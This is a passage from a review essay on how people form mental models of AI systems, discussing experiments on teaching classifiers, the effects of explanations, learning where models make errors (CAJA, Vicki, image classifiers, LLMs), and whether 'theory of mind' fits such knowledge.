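All the participants gave partial credit for wrong answers, but for different things. Suppose the robot picks two of the three correct cards, and its third pick breaks the rule in all four respects. A person who counts correct cards will give a fairly high score, while a person who checks the rule will give a very low one. If the robot picks three wrong cards that satisfy the rule in three respects out of four, the two people will swap scores. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each participant's scores to find out what that person rewarded. Nine people considered only the number of correct cards, seven only the rule, and 20 both.

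The researchers then used each person's formula to score millions of further attempts on smaller boards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. The best network solved all 1,000 new boards, the worst solved 3.2% of them, and the average was 62.9%.

Counting correct cards and checking the rule both give the right answer the highest score, so either looks like a sensible way to teach. But they may make very different demands on the learner. Anyone can check the rule by looking at the three chosen cards, but counting the correct cards requires knowing the solution, which the network has yet to learn. This may explain some of the gap between the networks. A teacher would need to know quite a lot about the learner to realize this. Even networks trained on the scores of people familiar with machine learning did not do significantly better (p = 0.13), though only 12 participants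 were in that group.

These participants could not discover that their scoring worked badly, because the researchers had fixed the robot's moves in advance and told them it would not learn during the session. The experiment therefore shows how people score before seeing any effect, and the formulas are more regular than real people's scores would be over millions of attempts. Even so, it shows that a teacher can be consistent, know the right answer every time and still teach badly.

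### What people learn from an explanation

If use alone often fails to correct people's beliefs, the obvious remedy is to explain how the system works. Kulesza and colleagues gave 30 of AuPair's 62 listeners an extra 15 minutes of teaching about what happened "behind the scenes". These listeners learned, for example, that the program treated artists as similar if people described them in similar words, and that it gave more weight to words that were common for one artist but rare for others. A listener with this structural knowledge can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer the station more precisely than "oldies".

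To measure soundness, the researchers asked six multiple-choice questions, each about which of four actions would best achieve some goal for the station. The score was

soundness = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 1 to 4 according to how many options the participant could rule out. The total can range from −24, for someone who is always certain and always wrong, to 24. A person with four right answers at full confidence and two wrong ones at a confidence of 2 would score 16 − 4 = 12.

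The listeners who received the explanation scored higher both straight after the tutorial (p = 0.004) and five days later (p < 0.001). Five days of use had not produced the gain that came from fifteen minutes of teaching. The results were nearly identical when the researchers counted only right and wrong answers, ignoring confidence.

A human tutor gave that explanation, but in their 2015 study, Kulesza and colleagues had the software explain itself, using a prototype of the kind of mail program that Alice uses. They gave 77 people half an hour to train it to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball, starting with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones. For 40 of the participants, the program explained every prediction. It showed the words that had affected the prediction, with the most influential ones largest, next to a chart of how many messages each folder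 held, and described how the words and folder sizes combined. These participants could also add or remove words and drag a bar to make a word count for more. The other 37 could only file messages in folders.

Afterwards, everyone saw three short training messages about swimming and tennis, followed by twelve new ones. They had to say where the program would file each new message and why. The researchers scored only the reasons, at up to two points each, because people could have predicted correctly by guessing. The group with explanations averaged 15.8 points out of 24, and the other group 10.4.

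About three-quarters of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. Everyone could see that a word like "hockey" would count, but people without explanations often missed that a word also counts if it just happens to occur in one folder's training messages. They scored 2.8 out of 8 on such questions, compared with 6.8 for people with explanations. They seem to have thought that the program judged messages by their topic. However, the group with explanations had a chart of the important words in front of them while they answered, so some of their advantage may have come from reading the chart rather than from anything they had learned in the previous half hour.

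Neither group understood that the size of the folders also affected the predictions. On questions about this, the group with explanations averaged 1.8 points out of 8 and the other group averaged 0.6, and most people in both groups got none right. The folder sizes had been on screen, with an explanation, for 30 minutes. The program let people change the words but not interact with the folder chart, which may be why they paid it little attention. The office workers who kept forgetting which sensors their screens had listed couldn't act on that information either.

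### Whether sounder models give better control

AuPair had no objective measure of success, since only the listener can say whether a station plays the right music. Kulesza and colleagues therefore asked people how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the program had been worth the effort. Listeners who had received the explanation were not significantly more satisfied than the others (p = 0.129). People with sounder mental models did not report significantly more satisfaction either, and soundness was only weakly related to whether they thought the effort worthwhile.

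People whose soundness scores rose most over the five days were more likely to say that the effort had been worth it (p = 0.041), although the change in score accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. They also spent less time on the program. Among listeners who had received the explanation, those whose scores rose more had also made more adjustments. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that better understanding helped people to adjust the station efficiently, but making adjustments may instead have improved their understanding. The researchers argue against this because the other group showed no such link. However, that result would also be expected if people need some correct idea of a program before they can learn from adjusting it.

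The 2015 paper cites this experiment as evidence that the quality of people's mental models correlates with their ability to control the system. That overstates the finding, which was about improvement in people's mental models and their own opinion of the results.

In the mail experiment, the classifiers of people who received explanations had an average F-score of 0.85 after half an hour, compared with 0.77 for the others, and each correction had improved the classifier about twice as much. But these participants also had a more powerful way of making corrections. Someone who adds "goalie" to the list of hockey words can improve the program considerably without understanding how it combines words. Kulesza and colleagues also report that people who scored higher on the test of understanding tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (ρ = 0.28) and covered both groups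 together. Since one group did better on both measures, a correlation could appear even if understanding made no difference within either group.

The advantage also depended on the program starting with only the ten most informative words, a limit meant to keep its explanations manageable. When the researchers retrained everyone's classifier on all the words in the messages they had filed, the group without explanations did better, with an F-score of 0.94 against 0.87. They had filed an average of 182 messages each. The group with explanations had filed an average of 47, and three of its members had filed none, because much of the group's time went to adjusting words. For the same number of corrections, people with explanations always did at least as well as those without, so the explanations and extra controls made teaching more efficient. But they also drew people away from the dull work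 of filing messages, which would have produced a better classifier.

One experiment suggests that an explanation can even do harm. In *From Use to Oversight* (April 2026), Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues had 48 people write a job application letter with an AI writing assistant, which offered up to five ways to continue the text whenever the writer pressed a key. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model generated the suggestions and how the writer's text and instructions influenced them.

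People who saw the longer video knew more about how the assistant worked (p < 0.01) and found it easier to use. But the two groups did not differ significantly on any of five measures of control: how often people requested, accepted and edited suggestions, how many instructions they gave, and how much of the letter they wrote themselves. The letters of those who saw the longer video were about as good as the other group's, except that they contained more language errors per word, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (p < 0.05).

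Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. The explanation could have encouraged this. The longer video told people that the program filtered the language model's suggestions before displaying them, which might well sound like quality control. The mistakes came from a separate step that the researchers had added, so knowing how the suggestions arose did not help people spot them. In the terms used earlier, the explanation was sound but incomplete, and it omitted what a writer checking for errors most needed to know.

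The result is fragile, though. In a pilot with eight people, the difference had gone the other way, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who got the fuller explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main experiment, 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the long one. Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of native language on the number of faulty suggestions people accepted, but a sample of 48 could easily miss one. The assistant also did not learn from its users, so the experiment tested how people check a system's output and is only indirect evidence about how they teach one.

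Together, the three experiments show that explanations can make mental models sounder, but none clearly shows that people gained better control because their models were sounder.

### How much a novice needs to know

If sounder models improve control so little, perhaps novices need only a functional model and can ignore how the system works. Norman's view that a mental model must be useful but need not be accurate supports this. Even the office worker who thought the manager set the colour by hand could probably use the screen well enough to decide when to knock.

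People who get no explanation of a mechanism tend to make one up. Nobody told Hong and colleagues' participants that the recognizer could read, or the office worker that the manager had a remote control. People built these structural beliefs from what they knew about human beings and other machines. A designer who teaches only the controls therefore can't assume that users will have only a functional model.

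Such beliefs can lead people to supply poor training data. A person who thinks the recognizer reads labels has a reason to photograph the front of the box every time, which gives the recognizer little information about the other sides. A person who thinks variety will confuse it takes 30 nearly identical pictures. It is hard to tell how much these beliefs hurt performance in the experiment, because everyone tested the recognizer on their own photographs. People who took more training photographs against plain backgrounds got lower F-scores, which fits the idea that too little variety hurts. But all the recorded features together explained only 28% of the differences in performance.

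A functional rule such as "Photograph each object from every side and in several rooms" could have prevented most of these mistakes, and it requires no knowledge of neural networks. Training people to teach can also work well. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) reports that novices trained to teach movements to a robot improved their teaching by 79% on average, and by 64% for movements they had not practised. The bad photographs therefore show that a false idea of how the system learns can do harm if no rule or explanation stops people from acting on it. They do not prove that novices need to understand the system in any depth.

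Rules don't help, however, with questions they don't cover. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, 26 people had their own hand in some of the photographs. Someone who knows only to vary the angle and the room can't tell whether this matters. It helps to know that the recognizer can use anything in the picture that distinguishes the three objects. A hand that appears equally often with all three is therefore mostly harmless, but if it appears with only one, the recognizer may treat it as part of that object. A novice can learn this in a sentence or two, with no mention of layers or training steps.

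## Learning where a system makes mistakes

Many people use a trained model without teaching it. For example, a doctor may use a program that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The doctor usually can't retrain the program, but must decide for each patient whether to act on its prediction. To decide well, the doctor needs to know which kinds of patients the program gets wrong, and knowing how it learns helps little with that.

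Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can acquire this knowledge from experience. They define the error boundary of a model h as a function f of an input x and the model's output h(x):

f(x, h(x)) = true if h(x) is the right answer for x, and false otherwise

A user's mental model of the error boundary is also a function, m(x′), which is true for the inputs on which the user trusts the model. Here x′ is the set of features the user can see, which may differ from those the model uses. For instance, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take their medicine, while the model has only the electronic records. Where f and m differ, the user either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

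The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different outputs. Suppose Alice has only two mail folders and wants every message that mentions hockey in Sports and everything else in Project. Her program puts a message in Sports only if it mentions hockey and comes from someone other than Bob. Two features, topic and sender, then give four kinds of message:

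| Message | Program's folder | Right folder | Program is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, from Bob | Project | Sports | wrong |
| Hockey, from someone else | Sports | Sports | right |
| No hockey, from Bob | Project | Project | right |
| No hockey, from someone else | Project | Project | right |

The decision boundary separates the second row from the other three, and the error boundary separates the first row from the other three. If Alice decided she wanted all of Bob's mail in Project, the program would no longer make any mistakes, but its decision boundary would not change.

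### An adviser with predictable faults

To study how people learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues used CAJA, a web game set on an assembly line. The player decides whether each passing object is defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommends an answer, and the player either accepts it or presses a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. Players can see properties such as an object's shape, colour and size, but not its contents.

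Marvin's mistakes follow a rule about the objects' visible features. Marvin might be wrong about every blue square, for example, and right about everything else. Players can do well only by finding that rule, because the game assigns the true labels at random and so nobody can learn to recognise a defective object.

A player earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for pressing "compute". The penalty is large because the game is meant to resemble decisions with high stakes. Bansal and colleagues' companion paper *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), which changes Marvin's error rule in the middle of the game, starts with an adviser that is right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, a player who always accepts can expect to earn, per object,

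0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 − 3.2 = 0 cents

which is no better than always pressing "compute". A player with a perfect mental model accepts every right answer and computes the rest, and so earns

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 cents

or $3.20 for every hundred objects. Knowing that Marvin is right 80% of the time is therefore worth nothing by itself. Accepting pays only if the player has reason to think that Marvin's chance of being right about this particular object is above 80%.

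### From small red circles to small circles

Players on Amazon Mechanical Turk improved with practice. Bansal and colleagues compared the players' earnings in each round with those of an ideal player who always knew when to trust Marvin, and the gap narrowed as the game went on. The gap was wider in rounds where Marvin was wrong, because a player lost 16 cents by mistakenly trusting Marvin but missed out on only 4 cents by not trusting it when it was right.

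One worker's choices show how such learning can go. Objects had three visible features, and Marvin was wrong about all small circles, whatever their colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. This rule was correct but too narrow, and the worker lost money several more times by trusting Marvin on small blue circles. The worker eventually learned to override those too, but then accepted another wrong answer about a small red circle. From then on, the worker treated all small circles alike and played perfectly. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

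The relapse suggests that the worker had been remembering two separate exceptions and lost track of one while learning the other. A rule can also be too broad. Someone who distrusted Marvin on all small objects would needlessly press "compute" for small squares, but each such mistake would cost a quarter as much as a false acceptance. Under these payoffs, a cautious player can get by with a rather crude mental model.

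### Which error rules people can learn

Players generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, probably in part because they had more rules to consider. If every feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 rules that combine values of two features, such as "small circles" or "red squares", and six features allow 60.

Making the error rule more complex also lowered scores if it added an "or". For example, players did better when Marvin was wrong only about red squares than when it was wrong about red squares and small circles. Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer models with simple error boundaries, even if those models are slightly less accurate.

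Adding a condition with "and" had the opposite effect. For a given number of visible features, players scored higher when the rule had more conditions. The researchers attributed this to the errors being more specific. With three two-valued features, there are eight kinds of object. A Marvin that fails on small objects fails on four of them, one that fails on small circles fails on two, and one that fails on small red circles fails on one, which a player can memorise without generalising. In the full version of the companion paper's study, however, players found rules with fewer conditions easier to learn.

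In all these games, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted the rule and right about every other. Real models' errors are seldom so consistent, so the researchers also made the errors partly random. In two versions of the game, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, but still right about everything else. The share of players who made the best choice rose over time and reached 100%. But the randomness made players warier. In the 70% version, there were many rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players trusted it. Some of this distrust may have been sensible, because accepting Marvin's answer about an object that fits the rule loses 10 cents on average (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 16), even though Marvin is sometimes right.

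In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not. Players hardly improved, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50%. If errors occur only on objects that fit the rule, players can learn from each error that the object fits. But when errors also occur on other objects, a player who has just lost 16 cents on a large green square can't tell whether the rule includes large green squares or the error was a fluke.

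The payoffs may have contributed to this failure. Outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its answer earned an average of

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 3.4 − 2.4 = 1 cent

compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Even a player who knew the rule perfectly would have gained little by using it, and would have suffered a painful loss in about one of every seven acceptances. Some players may have found the rule not worth looking for, or found it and given up on it.

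*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to noise in a different task, where people used explanations to predict an AI's decisions. They had 20 practice trials with feedback to work out how the explanations related to the decisions. Only people who received fully correct explanations predicted better than chance, and they did so within the first several trials. When 85% of the explanations were correct, people stayed near chance, much as they did at 70% and 55%.

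However, people can sometimes learn from a noisy pattern. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was more numerous. The colours were equally numerous and the AI was right half the time, so the only clue was the confidence it displayed with each answer. This clue was slightly noisy, so even an ideal observer could have reached only 97% accuracy with it. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be right, participants improved from 62% correct in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. They did about as well when the AI consistently overstated or understated its confidence.

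Compared with CAJA's two-sided version, this task had less noise and only one feature to consider, which the screen pointed out. But a false expectation could still get in the way. In one condition the AI was more likely to be right when it displayed low confidence, and participants there improved only from 42% to 69%. Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with the formula

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

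where c is the confidence that the AI displays and v is the user's estimate of the chance that it is right. The number b is the user's general trust, and w is how strongly the user responds to differences in confidence. At the start b was about 0.6, which means that people thought an AI displaying 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. To master the reversed signal, they had to turn w from positive to negative. In that condition, 44% of participants failed to get more than 60% correct over the last 20 trials, and their average w ended near zero. They had stopped believing that high confidence was a good sign, but had not noticed that it was a bad one.

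### How far the game can be trusted

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and then removed the lowest-scoring quarter, to exclude people who were not really trying. That leaves about 19 per condition, and the paper presents the comparisons as graphs without significance tests. The removal is the more serious problem, because a person who tries hard but never finds the rule is likely to score low, as is a person who clicks at random. Excluding both makes the players look better at learning than they were, so the 100% figure applies only to the more successful players. But it also makes the failure with two-sided errors more convincing, because performance stayed near 50% even without the worst players. The differences between conditions should also be fairly reliable if each condition lost its own lowest quarter.

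Because CAJA's labels are random, nobody has any expertise, so higher earnings must come from better knowledge of when to trust Marvin. In a study of real doctors, it would be hard to separate that knowledge from what they know about medicine. But random labels also prevent people from noticing that an answer looks wrong, which is the main way they catch mistakes outside the game. Li and Steyvers's participants had no real chance to check the AI's answers either, so both experiments measure how well people learn an error boundary when they have no other way to judge the answers.

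The game also gives players an unusual amount of feedback and help. They find out at once how each decision turned out, whereas the doctor may have to wait a month to learn whether a patient came back. Players who distrust Marvin can always get the right answer by pressing a button, but a doctor who rightly distrusts a prediction still has to make a better one.

### The mistakes of real models

CAJA's error rules are artificial, and people may find it much harder to learn the error boundary of a real classifier. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed 149 people photographs of baseball and other sports and asked whether an image classifier would label each one as baseball. Participants could tell baseball from other sports about 98% of the time when they saw a photograph by itself, so predicting the classifier's label amounted to predicting its mistakes.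 After each photograph, they learned the classifier's answer. They saw three blocks of 20 photographs, and the classifier labeled 14 correctly in each block.

A participant who assumed that the classifier was always right would therefore have scored 14 out of 20. People who saw only the photographs averaged 12.0 in the first block, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third, so even after 60 examples they did worse than if they had made that assumption. In the last two blocks, other participants also saw the four images that were most similar according to the features the classifier used. They reached 14.3 in the final block, barely better than assuming that the classifier was always right. The extra images also made these participants' own judgements of what was baseball less accurate, from 98.9% correct to about 93%.

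This was a hard test. The classifier was more than 90% accurate on its full collection, but the researchers had chosen photographs to include more mistakes, and many of these photographs had close neighbours from the other category. Sixty examples with 18 errors may also be too few to learn from. The CAJA worker needed around 45 rounds to learn a rule with two conditions, and a neural network's errors on photographs may not follow any rule that short.

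Glasgow and colleagues also asked people to explain their predictions, which gives some idea of how their stated mental models related to their scores. Participants who did poorly struggled to name any pattern, and one wrote that the only thing that had changed was "my confusion". One who did well had expected bats and gloves to matter, but came to think that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more. This fits the idea that better models lead to better predictions. However, the researchers chose which comments to analyse partly by how well people had scored, and they don't report how closely the quality of the explanations correlated with the scores.

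Whether a real model's error boundary can be learned at all depends on whether its errors cluster. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examined this for language models with two measures. For any group of questions,

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

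A pattern is worth knowing if both are high. "Complex problems" may cover most of a model's errors but also so many right answers that the warning is useless. The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means that the model gets at least one question in three wrong, and sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, had five skills above this level, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, accounting for 11.2%. (The count leaves out one skill with an accuracy of 0%, which would have been the easiest to learn.)

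Both models are old by now, but the problem they illustrate may get worse as models improve. A user who knew which one skill GPT-4o was error-prone in would still have had no warning of almost 89% of its errors. The models often answer correctly within an error-prone group and sometimes make mistakes outside it. In CAJA's terms, these error boundaries have errors on both sides, which is the condition in which CAJA's players failed to learn.

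People may also pay more attention to how often a system fails than to where it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people saw an AI make mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of attempts to generate diagrams. People who saw more errors used it less, but errors on easy diagrams, which might seem more alarming, did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The study leaves open whether people find such uneven error patterns easy to learn.

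*Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on mental models and human-AI teams from the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, takes up the same issue as CAJA. It assumes that a team's performance depends on people detecting errors and understanding how the system behaves, as well as on the AI's overall accuracy. It notes that little earlier work has compared different patterns of AI errors.

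### Telling people where a model fails

If people learn an error boundary slowly from experience, telling them about it may be better. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found in three experiments that describing how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

Stringham and colleagues tested whether people could learn to anticipate a language model's mistakes from descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses. Twenty people said whether they would use the model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from anatomy to marketing. They then studied the descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009). The study had no comparison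 group, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions twice. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends, after online workers in a pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

An earlier experiment with the same descriptions found no benefit, but it measured how accurately people answered the questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, because a person may know the model is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question. CAJA avoids this problem with its "compute" button.

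The improvement was uneven across subjects. Participants' accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly fit. A user told the rule must still recognise the cases it covers, which is easy for small circles and much harder for questions in ordinary language.

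## Theory of mind applied to AI systems

Most people predict one another fairly well without learning lists of rules, so some researchers compare learning about an AI system with getting to know a person. They borrow the psychological term "theory of mind", which means attributing mental states such as beliefs and intentions to oneself and others.

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because attributing them helps predict behaviour. Their subject was Sarah, a 14-year-old chimpanzee, who watched four short films of a person in a cage struggling to reach bananas. The trainer paused each film near its end and gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and made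 all three mistakes on the same problem.

Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah understood what the person wanted and knew, but they considered other explanations. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of actions and picked the photograph that completed it. Or she might have imagined herself in the cage and chosen what she would have done, which involves attributing a purpose to the person but no knowledge. In that case, she should have made the same choice whoever was in the film, so they proposed changing the actor.

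Someone who correctly predicts an AI system's answer may have attributed a belief to the system, noticed a pattern in its past answers, or just assumed that it would answer as they would. Premack and Woodruff left open whether the chimpanzee Sarah's theory of mind was accurate or complete. In their sense, a theory of mind belongs to whoever makes the prediction, and it can be wrong.

### Who is modelling whom

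In research on AI, "theory of mind" can refer to people modelling an AI system, an AI system modelling people, or each modelling the other.

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) argues that people who work with an AI system need a "theory of AI's mind", meaning a grasp of its strengths, weaknesses, beliefs and quirks. This does not require understanding the system's internal workings, so it is a functional mental model in the terms used earlier.

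An AI system models people when it infers what they want, know or believe. Peltola and colleagues' word-search program did this in a simple way by assuming that users planned their answers. Much of the recent debate about theory of mind in AI is about whether language models can make such inferences, but the answer has little bearing on whether users understand the system. Alice can learn to predict her mail program even though it has no representation of her, and she could misunderstand a program that modeled her very well.

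*Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2024) describes how a user and an AI system interpret each other. In this account, the system interprets the user from what the user writes. The user infers from the response how the system has interpreted them, and forms a view of the system. The user's next message then leads the system to revise its interpretation. Misunderstandings can therefore reinforce each other. A person who thinks that a chatbot can't follow complicated language will write simple commands, and the chatbot may infer that the person has simple needs.

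Wang and Goel summarise a study of how a program might infer what people think of it. About 376 students could ask a virtual teaching assistant questions over ten weeks, and every two weeks they rated how humanlike, intelligent and likeable it was. Wordier questions went with lower ratings, and more readable, positive and varied questions went with higher ratings. This suggests that a program could monitor its users' opinions of it through the wording of their questions, but users can have an opinion of how likeable a program is without knowing what it will do.

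Their other study tested how people react when an AI system gets their personality wrong. The researchers interviewed 20 students and surveyed another 198, showing them descriptions of their personalities that an AI had supposedly generated. The researchers had written the descriptions themselves and made some of them wrong on purpose. Some people who received a wrong description thought there was some truth in it, and some blamed themselves for the error. In a mutual process, the user is supposed to notice and correct such mistakes, but some participants deferred to the description even though it was about their own personality.

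Giving an AI agent a model of its user does not necessarily improve collaboration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people work with language-model agents on a shared task in real time. According to the summary by Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, the agent's theory-of-mind capability had no significant effect on team performance, but improving people's understanding of the agent did help. Two-way communication sometimes made performance worse, and participants reported that it increased their mental workload.

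### Predicting a system called Vicki

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could acquire a theory of AI's mind for a system that answers questions about pictures, which they called Vicki. Given a photograph and a question such as "What color is the umbrella?", Vicki picks one of 1,000 possible answers. It was among the better systems of its time and answered 62% of a standard set of questions correctly, compared with 83% for people.

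Vicki's mistakes followed some patterns. It could not count, and often answered "2" when a question began with "How many". When asked the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole picture. It also had to answer every question, even one about the colour of a woman's shirt when there was no woman in the photograph.

Two tasks measured how well people understood Vicki. In failure prediction, which tests whether people know the error boundary, they saw a photograph and a question and judged whether Vicki would answer correctly. They did not see Vicki's answer, because they could then have checked it themselves. In knowledge prediction, which tests whether people know the trained model's answers, they chose the exact answer Vicki would give from its list of 1,000.

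In a survey, 88 people who knew only that Vicki was an AI trained to answer questions about images expected too much of it. They predicted that it would be right about 75% of the time, but it was right about 62%. They were often confident in its counting. Their predictions of success or failure were correct 59.9% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success. When the researchers gave successes and failures equal weight, people did a little better than chance, at 54%. Such optimism is common. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that people expect AI agents to do better than other people and to vary less across types of problem.

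In the main experiment, each person saw one question paired with 100 different photographs. The first 50 were for training and the other 50 were the test. During training, one group learned after each prediction what Vicki had done, while the other group made the same predictions without feedback. Nobody got feedback during the test, which gave these results:

| Task | Without feedback | With feedback | Simple guessing rule |
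|---|---|---|---|
| Will Vicki be right? | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% (always "yes") |
| What will Vicki answer? | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (Vicki's commonest answer to that question) |

The first two columns compare different people, so the difference between them estimates how much people learned from feedback but doesn't measure any individual's improvement. The samples were small, with two people for each combination of question, task and condition, and each average covers 14 people.

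The result for exact answers is more impressive. Participants predicted Vicki's answers better than a rule that always gives its most common answer to the question, so they must have learned something about how its answers varied with the photograph. They also couldn't have succeeded by giving their own answers, because the researchers had paired questions with random photographs for this task, and most of the questions didn't apply to their photographs. If a question is about an umbrella and the photograph doesn't show one, participants have no answer of their own to give and have to know what Vicki does in such cases. Much like Premack and Woodruff's proposal to change the actor, this pairing separates knowing about the other from imagining oneself in its place.

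The gain in predicting failures is harder to interpret. Each participant saw only one of the seven questions, so they could quickly learn from feedback whether Vicki usually got it right. Someone who learned that Vicki was nearly always right about rain, or usually wrong about the time of day, could beat 58.3% without knowing which photographs led to errors. The guessing rule in the table makes the same prediction for all seven questions, so beating it doesn't rule out this explanation. This shortcut wasn't available to Glasgow and colleagues' participants, who barely learned to predict an image classifier's mistakes.

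Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried to speed up learning by showing people groups of 4 to 16 photographs to which Vicki gave the same answer. During training, people guessed 68.7% of the answers correctly with groups, compared with 49.3% with single photographs. But on the test, which used single photographs, those who had trained on groups scored 41.6%, compared with 51.1% for those who had trained on single photographs. Looking for what a group had in common seems to have kept people from learning what to look for in each photograph.

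Vicki was a fixed system that never learned from the participants, so they came to know how a trained model behaves but not how further training would change it. A participant who discovered that Vicki usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?" would not know whether correcting this would take ten photographs of rain or ten thousand.

### Why confidence scores and attention maps did not help

The researchers gave 84 other people feedback and information about Vicki's internal state. Some saw bars showing Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers, but not the answers themselves. Others saw attention maps, which highlight the parts of the photograph and the words of the question that most influenced the answer. A third group saw a similar map of the photograph that a separate technique, Grad-CAM, had computed from the network.

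None of these displays significantly improved people's predictions in either task, and some scores were lower than with feedback alone. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the displays that weren't there. But with only 14 people for each display and task, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

The confidence display may also have been of little help in predicting Vicki's success. A simple automatic rule, which predicted success whenever Vicki's confidence in its top answer was high enough, was correct about 60% of the time, barely better than always predicting success. A neural network trained on Vicki's scores for all 1,000 answers reached 81%, so the scores contained useful information, but not in a form that a person could read from five bars. Most participants in Li and Steyvers's study did learn to use a confidence figure,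 but that figure indicated almost perfectly whether the AI was right.

An attention map shows which parts of an image the system attended to, but not how it interpreted them. If Vicki attends to the sky and answers "no" to a question about rain, the map looks the same whether Vicki recognised fine weather or would have answered "no" anyway.

### Whether this knowledge deserves the name

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' results show that people can learn to predict an AI system, but not that "theory of mind" is the right name for what they learned. One can set out the case for the name as follows:

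1. People predict the behaviour of complex systems by attributing beliefs and goals to them.
2. This method works for AI systems.
3. Therefore, what people know about an AI system deserves to be called a theory of its mind.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the best-known account of the method in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett contrasts this with the design stance, in which one predicts that a thing will do what it was built to do, and the physical stance, in which one predicts its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. The intentional stance is useful for predicting what a chess program will do, for example.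 Few opponents could predict a move from the program's code, but any decent player can predict that it will save a threatened queen if it can.

People talk about AI systems as if they had minds. *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?* (2026) notes that people attribute mental states to robots as well as to animals and fictional characters. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, writes that people describe AI systems as knowing or wanting things even when they know that the systems have no inner life. But people may use such words without basing their predictions on them. Several of the office workers studied by Tullio and colleagues explained their screens in terms of averages or lists of rules. The students in Wang and Goel's study of wrong personality descriptions reasoned that the AI worked like a machine, a human or magic, and could hold more than one of these views at once.

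The attributions also depend on more than how a system behaves. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that a change in presentation is enough to alter them. People also have general stereotypes. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports that they consistently see AI as driven by reason and humans as driven by emotion. General beliefs about AI will not help people tell where a particular system fails.

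Whether attributing beliefs and goals works depends on what one wants to predict. The obvious way to take the intentional stance towards Vicki is to assume that it sees the photograph and wants to answer correctly. This predicts that Vicki will always be right, which is the rule that scored 58.3%. People learned from feedback where this assumption fails. One could describe the pattern in its answers about rain as "Vicki believes that it never rains", but this predicts no more than "Vicki usually answers no". Dennett himself thought that we have to give up the intentional stance when a system malfunctions, but malfunctions are what people most need to know about.

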